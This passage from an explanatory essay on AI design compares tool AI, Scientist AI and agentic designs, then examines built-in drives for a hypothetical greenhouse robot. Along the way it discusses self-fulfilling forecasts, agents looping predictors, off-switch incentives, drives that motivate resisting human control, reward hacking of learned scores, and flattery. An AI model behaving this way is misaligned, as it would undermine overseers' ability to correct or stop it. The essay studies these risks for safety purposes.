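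Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but haven't measured them for a real system. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which rarely occur by chance and which training doesn't reward. The bound doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent built around the predictor. The relabeling is also still a list of requirements, and no finished program meets them.

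The table compares the three designs by what each leaves to the machine.

| Design | What starts it? | What does it choose? | How long does it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Usually a person, though a timer is allowed | It ranks actions, and a person picks one | Until it has reported |
| Structured agency | An assignment from people | Details within a plan that people chose | Until its assigned job ends |
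| Scientist AI | A question from a person or program | Which theories to consider, with no preferred outcome | Until it has answered |

Scientist AI has the most funding but is at an early stage of development. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hadn't decided what it would sell. That month, Nvidia donated computing resources to LawZero for training and evaluating the main components. According to LawZero, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

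### Putting the predictor in a loop

A loop could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly querying it for what someone trying to rob a bank would do next and carrying out the answers. The predictor wouldn't change, and each answer would be an honest prediction, but the loop and the predictor together would pursue the robbery.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 proposal. They suggest having another copy of the system estimate the probability that an answer would lead to harm, and withholding the answer if that probability is too high. This protects a service that its owner controls, but someone who stole the parameters could run the system without the check, so they also rely on computer security, regulation and international treaties.

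The owner may have an honest reason to add a loop, too. *Tools want to become agents* considers an owner who asks a planning tool how best to use the owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. In Karnofsky's version, a person would read that recommendation and could refuse it. But if the plan is more efficient, refusing it means using more resources to get the same result.

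*LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes that it might be safer to develop agents earlier, while planners are still weak. If developers keep improving passive planners first, the first agents to use them will start out with very good planning abilities. This argument assumes that people will build powerful agents regardless, and developing them earlier gives up the time that passive systems might provide for safety research. Still, a model's passivity gives little protection if anyone who can run it can also write the loop that makes it act as an agent.

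### Forecasts that come true

Even without a loop, a predictor can affect the world through the people who read its answers. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 20% of the time. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would both be accurate once published.

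A system rewarded in training for forecasts that prove right after publication would score better by announcing a 99% chance of bank failure than a 20% chance. Its average logarithmic penalty would be 0.08 bits for the 99% forecast and 0.72 bits for the 20% one, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. It would have learned to cause bank failures although nobody gave it a goal concerning banks. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists this among the problems with question-answering systems, because changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. A system might also steer its users towards easy, useless questions.

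Training on fixed data removes the reward for causing the failure, but it doesn't settle which of the two accurate forecasts to publish. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence, which gives a forecast of 20% here. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves the choice to separate code that follows a written rule. The rule still reflects somebody's preference between the forecasts, but people can inspect it.

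These replies address the motive for steering people more effectively than the steering itself. Suppose depositors withdraw their money as soon as the forecast probability of a bank failing exceeds 10%. Publishing an honest forecast of 20% would then cause the bank to fail, even though the system gains nothing from it. The separate code could withhold the forecast, but then depositors would get no warning.

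### Does choosing make a system smarter?

Gwern's main argument is that agents will beat tools both commercially and in intelligence. The commercial argument is that people are slow and expensive, so a system that has to wait for a person loses to one that doesn't. The argument about intelligence is that learning and thinking also involve choices, such as which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run.

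Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. Ten tests at evenly spaced temperatures narrow the answer to a range of about 91 degrees. If the engineer instead runs each test at the middle of the remaining range, ten tests narrow it to about 1 degree. The second method is more precise because the engineer uses each result to choose the next test.

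But a tool can recommend the next temperature and leave a technician to run the test. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue in the 2025 proposal that a predictor can help to design experiments without being an agent. Leaving the tests to a technician keeps the full benefit of choosing each temperature and only adds delay. If each test takes a minute and each approval an hour, the ten tests take about ten hours rather than ten minutes. That might be acceptable in a materials laboratory, but not for a program that learns from millions of attempts at a game.

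Other defenders of tools reply that most of a language model's abilities come from predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing any actions. An agent may therefore need only a small program on top of a large predictor. This weakens the claim that a system has to act to become intelligent, but not the commercial argument, because an agent would be cheap to build once the predictor exists.

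### A fault at one in the morning

Waiting for a question can be costly when nobody knows there is something to ask. Suppose a cold store holds $20,000 worth of vaccines, and twice a year its cooling unit fails at one in the morning. The vaccines spoil by five, but the staff don't arrive until seven. The sensors also give ten false alarms a year.

A system that only answers questions will explain the fault correctly when someone asks at seven, but by then the stock is ruined. A second version monitors the sensors and calls a technician, who costs $200 per visit and misses one call in ten. A third starts a backup unit, which costs $500 each time and always saves the stock.

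| What the system may do | False alarms | Real faults | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Watch and call a technician | $2,000 | $4,400 | $6,400 |
| Watch and start the backup unit | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

Nearly all the savings come from letting the system start by itself and report. Letting it act as well saves only another $400. But if the technician missed half the calls, the version that only reports would cost $22,400 a year, and the case for letting the system act would be much stronger. Bengio and colleagues think that agents with narrow abilities and few available actions might be safe enough to operate, and a system that can only switch on a backup unit is a good candidate.

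A designer could also keep the predictor passive and use a timer to query it every minute about whether the cooling unit is failing. That would catch this fault because somebody anticipated it, but it would miss a leaking door seal unless the queries also covered door seals. To notice problems that nobody anticipated, some part of the system has to decide what to look into.

### What companies sell and people use

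Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Codex and OpenClaw are examples of more agentic products.

LawZero's plans are stronger evidence, since its founder would prefer a different path. Its first product is due to be a guardrail that checks what other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, are about to do, and blocks actions that look too dangerous. The guardrail never starts anything itself, but it may run thousands of times a day because the agents it checks act so often. Patriquin reports that LawZero might eventually offer a complete model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, but for now even the best-funded of these passive designs is entering the market as a component for agents.

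This supports Gwern's prediction about what companies would build, but it is weaker evidence about what customers prefer. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at the consulting firm KPMG in Canada, told Patriquin that the opacity of AI models has kept companies from adopting AI from end to end. He thinks people use these systems without trusting them, and that this gap is widening. This is only one expert's judgment. A direct test would be to offer companies the same model with and without permission to act, and record which version they use for which jobs.

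A customer who chooses an agent also doesn't bear all of its risks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio says the recent incidents included agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Much of the harm from an attack like the one on Hugging Face falls on organizations that never chose to use the agent. Customers can therefore choose agents even where tools would be better for society as a whole. Insurance could shift some of that cost back to buyers, and Patriquin reports that major insurers have already balked at covering losses related to AI.

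## Which drives could be built in, and how would they be limited?

Suppose the owner of a greenhouse wants a robot to look after the plants at night without waiting for instructions. A checklist would cover only the jobs she thought of. If she builds in drives instead, she specifies what should matter to the robot, and the robot works out which jobs to do.

An engineer first has to choose which variables the robot tracks. A robot that tracks only a water tank and its own battery will roll past a broken window. For each variable, the engineer decides whether any level counts as enough and what the robot loses by acting. The engineer must also set a rule for when one drive gives way to another and, finally, decide whether later learning may change any of these choices.

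### When is the tank full enough?

The tank now contains 70 liters. The robot can fetch 10 liters per trip from a well, and each trip carries a penalty of 2 points for wear and electricity. One possible drive awards a point for every liter added, without limit. Another has a set point of 100 liters and rewards the robot for shrinking the gap between the current amount and the set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The strength of this second drive is the square of the gap, divided by 100, so it starts at 9 and falls to 4 after one trip.

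| Trip | Water afterward | Net gain, unbounded drive | Net gain, drive with a set point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 liters | 8 | 3 |
| Second | 90 liters | 8 | 1 |
| Third | 100 liters | 8 | −1 |
| Fourth | 110 liters | 8 | −3 |

The robot with the set point makes two trips and stops, because closing the last small gap isn't worth the wear. It sets out again when the level drops below 85. The other robot gains 8 points from every trip, however many it has made, so once the tank overflows it has a reason to look for more tanks.

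Raising the penalty doesn't give the unbounded drive a stopping point. Every trip earns 10 points, so the robot would still never stop if the penalty were 9, and a penalty of 11 would keep it from fetching any water, even if the tank were empty and the plants were dying. Diminishing returns work better. If each trip earned half as much as the one before, the first four would earn 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points before subtracting the penalty of 2, so the robot would stop after three. But it would stop only because of the penalty, and if cheaper electricity lowered the penalty enough, the robot would make more trips.

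A set point has its own problems. If rain raises the tank to 130 liters, the robot earns a net 3 points by pouring 10 liters away, which its owner may not want. The engineer can prevent this by counting only shortages. A harder problem is that a set point limits how much water the robot wants but not what it will do to secure that amount. A robot driven to have 100 liters every day for the next ten years might dig a second well or lock the gate to the first. It needs a separate limit on effort, or a drive that covers only the next few days.

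Whether a drive can be satisfied also affects how it competes with others. Suppose opening a vent on a hot night always earns 7 points and fetching water always earns 8. The robot will fetch water all night while the plants overheat. With set points, the gain from fetching water shrinks as the tank fills, until opening a vent earns more and the robot does that instead.

### Language models that lose the balance

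An engineer might hope to avoid the arithmetic by telling a language model to keep everything near its target. In *BioBlue*, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in simple text simulations with many steps. At each step, the model read the current levels and chose what to do next. Depending on the simulation, it had to keep one variable near a target, harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, keep several variables near their targets, or build up more than one quantity when each had diminishing returns.

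The models often started well, which suggests that they understood the task. Later in a run, some began to increase a variable without regard to its target, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest. Most runs that failed this way didn't recover, though others succeeded to the end. These failures occurred mainly in the simulations with several objectives.

Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that language models lean towards maximizing a single quantity, even though their behavior looks more balanced. The models may also have been copying their own earlier choices from the transcript, as Kozachek and Srivastava's agents may have done when they kept re-reading files. Restarting the model with the same levels but a blank history would help to separate these explanations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, an engineer who needs the robot to stop at 100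 liters would be wise to have an ordinary program compute the gap and use the language model only to plan the trip.

### A part that learning can't touch

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed putting such drives in an agent's cost module, which rates the agent's discomfort with a single number. The agent also has a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. The agent imagines several sequences of actions, the cost module rates each predicted result, and the agent carries out the sequence with the lowest total discomfort.

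The cost module has two parts. One, the intrinsic cost, computes immediate discomfort, such as from damage to the agent or a broken rule of behavior, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. LeCun's examples for a robot include low energy, overheating and excessive force on its limbs. He also suggests making it feel "good" when it stands up, meets something new, receives praise or sees joy in people nearby. LeCun wanted engineers to set the intrinsic cost permanently, so that learning could not alter it and the agent would not drift towards bad behavior.

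The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Suppose the greenhouse robot feels no discomfort until its battery falls below 20%, and the battery is now at 40%. Past trips to the far well from this level ended with a flat battery and a discomfort of 8. The critic therefore adds 8 to any plan that includes the far well. If a trip to the near well scores 3, the robot chooses that trip, even though it feels no discomfort yet.

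A slide from LeCun (2022) shows several intrinsic terms, *IC*, alongside several learned ones, *TC*. With a weight for each, the cost of a predicted state *s* is:

*C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *uᵢ* × *ICᵢ*(*s*) + Σⱼ *vⱼ* × *TCⱼ*(*s*)

LeCun lets another component, the configurator, adjust the intrinsic cost so that different drives matter at different times. This could undo some of the protection that comes from fixing the drives. If the configurator can set the weight on hunger to zero, the hunger term has no effect, even though the term itself hasn't changed. Engineers would therefore also have to limit how far the configurator can change the weights.

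### Guardrails as part of the objective

In an August 2025 post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, LeCun proposed designing AI systems so that they can pursue only the goals people give them, within built-in guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of these guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared the guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

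The agent applies its guardrails in the same search that finds its plan. In the diagrams in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, the agent adds a task cost for the final predicted state to guardrail costs for the states along the way. Suppose the robot can carry a hot pipe past a worker, with a task cost of 10 and a guardrail cost of 30, or take a longer route with a task cost of 25 and no guardrail cost. It takes the longer route because 25 is less than 40. But if a failing heater raises the longer route's task cost to 60, the robot goes past the worker, because 40 is now the lower total.

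An engineer can avoid this by making the guardrail a strict limit that no urgency can outweigh. The robot may then find no acceptable plan, and somebody has to decide what it does when that happens. Standing still is the obvious default, but it doesn't suit a robot already holding the hot pipe. Neither a strict guardrail nor one that can be outweighed helps if the world model fails to predict that the worker will step into the aisle.

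LeCun contrasts this with language models. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning". A guardrail in the search has the advantage of applying to every plan the agent considers, including plans unlike any in its training. This advantage depends on how well the guardrail detects danger in those unfamiliar plans.

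Unlike an agent that can act only on objectives people give it, LeCun's 2022 agent, with its hunger and curiosity, would start work of its own choosing. He still presents that design in his 2026 slides as part of his long-term vision. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he now predicts that AI systems will resemble research assistants for a long time, and says that "we will still tell them what to work on". He also expects them to be curious in a limited way. When such a system can't reliably predict what an action will do, it should try the action and correct its model.

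### Could evolution choose the fixed part?

LeCun has also worked on a more independent design. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a controller that determines when an agent explores, plans or acts. The controller tracks the agent's uncertainty and prediction errors, bodily signals such as energy and damage, and a few important sights, such as a looming object or a face looking straight at the agent. The controller stays fixed while the rest of the agent learns throughout its life.

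Engineers would find this controller through an automated search rather than write it by hand. The search would try many versions, run each agent through a whole simulated life, and keep the versions that did well. People would choose the simulated worlds and define what counts as doing well. Singh and colleagues searched for rewards in a similar way, with much simpler simulated animals.

Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that this would require simulating millions of lives. If each life took an hour to compute, a million would take one machine about 114 years, or a thousand machines about six weeks. Simulating a useful life may take far longer. The researchers think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

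No individual agent could rewrite the resulting drive system, but nobody would have designed it in detail either. Its controller might react to whatever happened to predict success in the simulated worlds. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people should be able to audit and constrain the controller. That would be easier with a short table of rules than with a large neural network, so the controller's form may matter as much as the fact that agents can't change it.

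*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) describes a looser kind of control. Its signals for curiosity, stress and confidence adjust how randomly the agent acts, how fast it learns and how much one update may change its behavior. They change how the agent works but don't give it a new purpose. The paper reports better results than standard methods when the environment changed or rewards were rare. It also suggests raising a language model's randomness when it repeats itself. That might have got the agents in the invented office out of their re-reading loops, but it wouldn't have given them a reason to stop.

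### Nobody has written down kindness

Steven Byrnes agrees with much of LeCun's design, which resembles Byrnes's own division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. He objects that LeCun specifies too little about the steering. He argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) that nobody knows what code for the intrinsic cost would make a highly capable agent kind or willing to accept human control.

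Byrnes says some of the suggested drives could give an agent reasons to resist human control. An agent that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure that people can't refuse to recharge it. It might sweet-talk them, or arrange to recharge without asking. An agent that dislikes pain has a reason to keep people from hurting it, and a curious one has a reason to escape boring work. Removing these three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that wants to design better solar cells could also find power and resources useful. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. Byrnes points out that people without normal social feelings may return kindness only as long as it benefits them.

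To test the kinder drives, he tries to turn LeCun's brief description into a program. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on, for example, whether a person nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a neural network to predict the combined score, then freeze the network and place it in the intrinsic cost.

The network would give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds and drugged until they thanked the robot. The robot might also discover that films of happy people earn a good score, and that certain odd textures in a film earn a better one. It would be searching for the network's mistakes, because it couldn't tell a mistakenly high score from a correct one.

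The critic adds a separate source of error. It learns from costs the agent has already experienced, so its estimate for a completely new plan may be very inaccurate. Training corrects the critic when its estimate differs from the fixed cost, but only after the agent has acted. This is tolerable if the greenhouse robot wrongly expects a charger to work, but much worse if the plan can't be undone. Byrnes considers penalizing unfamiliar plans, but thinks the obvious ways of doing so would also stop the agent from learning and inventing.

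A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that LeCun's cost module receives the agent's processed description of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this could make the scoring harder, since people would have to label internal states they can't easily interpret. Those states also change meaning as the agent learns, while the cost module stays fixed. A pattern that once stood for "person smiling" might later stand for something else. Another reader suggested slowing the agent's learning enough for people and safeguards to keep up, which would give up some of the adaptability LeCun wants.

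Fixed detectors in animals can be crude. Dupoux and colleagues note that infants' preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. This works for infants because most such shapes they see are faces, but a powerful agent with the same preference could satisfy it by producing large numbers of T shapes.

LeCun's later emphasis on assigned objectives removes some of the drives Byrnes worries about, including hunger and curiosity. It doesn't answer the objection about kindness, because empathy is still on the list of guardrails. An engineer can begin to define "don't run people over" in terms of distance and speed, but nobody has a comparable definition of empathy. Early proposals like LeCun's 2022 paper normally leave out details, but Byrnes argues that this detail should be worked out before the rest, because otherwise researchers may learn how to build a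 powerful agent before they know how to make it care about anyone.

### Five candidates

The five drives that researchers suggest most often would lead the greenhouse robot to start quite different things.

| Drive | What the robot might start | When it would be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | Charging, or replacing a worn wheel | When its battery is full and it finds no faults |
| Curiosity | Turning an unlabeled valve | When it has nothing left to learn |
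| Empowerment | Clearing a blocked aisle, or fetching the key to the shed | When it can't find a situation with more options |
| Approval | Sweeping the floor before the owner arrives | When it has had enough praise, if the engineer defines "enough" |
| Care for others | Bringing water to a worker who looks overheated | When everyone nearby appears to be well |

**Self-maintenance** is the easiest drive to measure and satisfy. The main difficulty is deciding how much discomfort to assign to being switched off. Suppose the robot expects a total discomfort of 5 if it stays on. If being off counts as 0, the robot can reduce its discomfort by switching itself off, and if being off counts as 100, it has a strong reason to stop anyone else from switching it off. The engineer wants the robot to be indifferent, which requires the two values to match, but the expected discomfort changes from hour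 to hour. One partial solution is to let the robot satisfy the drive by reporting a fault and parking safely, so that it doesn't have to secure its own electricity. Scarcity makes this drive more dangerous, as when some of Masumori and Ikegami's agents attacked their neighbors for energy.

The strongest reason to include **curiosity** is that a curious robot finds problems nobody anticipated, but it also runs experiments that people would have rejected. LeCun gives the example of eight-month-old babies, who repeatedly throw toys off a highchair and watch them fall. A robot that learned about gravity by dropping seed trays would ruin the seedlings. The engineer could penalize each test so that the robot experiments less often, and forbid a list of the most harmful tests. The engineer could also confine the experiments to a simulation or a spare corner of the greenhouse.

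**Empowerment**, a drive to increase the robot's own options, seems the least suitable on its own. The robot would collect keys, tools and permissions whether or not it had a use for them, and a person who can stop it reduces its options. *AvE* (Du and colleagues, 2020) instead has an assistant increase a person's options. Such a robot would unlock the shed for the owner and then move out of her way. It could still go wrong by keeping open a choice she wants to close, or by giving her more control at the workers' expense.

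A robot that seeks **approval** doesn't need to know what people value, because they tell it. But it learns to do what earns praise, which may include hiding a broken pot. Something similar has happened in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' ratings. That reward wasn't a drive in the finished model. A robot that sought approval while it worked could adapt its flattery to each person, and unless the engineer specified how much praise was enough, it might keep interrupting its owner to ask whether she was pleased.

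**Care for others** is the most ambitious candidate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argued in August 2025 that people won't be able to keep much smarter machines subservient. He suggested that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it treats humans as its babies (Fortune, 2025). His model is a mother, who lets her baby influence her even though she is more intelligent.

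A mother also overrules her child when it reaches for a stove, and a caring robot might likewise lock the greenhouse to keep its owner from working in the heat. LeCun pairs empathy with subservience to prevent this, but the two conflict whenever somebody asks for something that would hurt them, and the engineer must again choose how much weight to give each. LeCun also observes that parental instincts spill over, so that people nurture helpless animals of species they might otherwise eat. This could be reassuring, since it suggests that care can extend beyond its original target, but it equally suggests that a care drive will respond to anything that gives the right cues, so a robot might lavish attention on a doll.

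A greenhouse robot may not need any of the five broader drives. Water level, temperature and unreported faults are easy to measure and have natural set points, and a robot that tracked them would start most of the useful work. The broader drives become attractive when the engineer can't list the variables in advance, which is also when it is hardest to predict what the robot will do because of them.

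### Something at stake

All of these drives could be numbers in a program. Kismet, the robot head with a social drive, came to no harm when its loneliness value drifted. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019) that a machine would behave more intelligently if something were really at stake for it.

Man and Damasio start from the question of whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. Living things have to keep their bodies within certain limits or die, and Man and Damasio think that feelings are the mind's way of registering how well this is going. They propose robots made of soft materials with sensors throughout, which could detect a tear, a squeeze or a change in temperature. They consider it an advantage that such a body is easier to damage than a metal one, because a robot that can be hurt by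 a thorn has its own standard for judging a path through roses. Its engineer doesn't have to score every path. They expect such machines to adapt better to new environments and perhaps to have an equivalent of feeling.

The vulnerability may not have to be real. A metal robot could learn the same route if its program lowered a number whenever the robot brushed a thorn. The soft body does supply richer information, and its damage signal can't easily stop matching what the robot can still do. But a sensor in the skin doesn't affect behavior unless the control program uses it, just as the patients with auto-activation deficit felt heat but didn't move away.

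Man and Damasio would also give their robot self-preservation as a basic aim, which raises the off-switch problem. They suggest linking the robot's feelings to those of others, so that harm to a person would feel bad to the robot. That would be valuable if it worked, but it is the same empathy drive that Byrnes says nobody can yet specify.

The other objection is that if things can go well or badly for a robot, its owner may wrong it by leaving it damaged or switching it off for good. Dupoux and colleagues raise this about their own design, writing that the moral status of an agent is unresolved if it processes bodily signals in a way that works like pain or fear. LeCun expected in 2022 that agents of the kind he proposed would "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions", though an equivalent in function need not involve any experience. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher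 Thomas Metzinger calls for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, because people might create suffering on a huge scale before they could recognize it.

A set point alone is very weak evidence of an interest. A thermostat has a set point, but hardly anyone thinks that a cold room is bad for the thermostat. People who believe that feeling requires a living body will likewise deny that anything can be bad for the soft robot. Man and Damasio can't so easily dismiss the worry that it might have interests, because the nearer they come to building what they describe, the stronger the case for taking its interests seriously.

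The signs of the numbers don't show whether a robot is more like a creature that suffers when hungry or one that enjoys being fed. Suppose one engineer gives a robot −5 for every hungry hour and 0 for every other hour, while another gives 0 for a hungry hour and 5 for every other hour. The second robot scores 5 more per hour whatever it does, so over a fixed period two perfect planners would behave identically. The difference in scoring affects their behavior only if they can end the period early. The first robot might then switch itself off to avoid further losses, while the second would have a reason to stay on.

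An engineer who isn't sure whether a robot can feel anything can still reduce the possible harm to it. The engineer can give each drive a set point the robot can reach, since an unbounded drive would leave it permanently short of something. The engineer can also use a mild damage signal where that is enough to change the robot's route, and have the robot power down before its battery runs low. Most of these choices would also make the robot safer for people. However, if a robot must act quickly in an emergency, a very mild drive may not get it moving in time.
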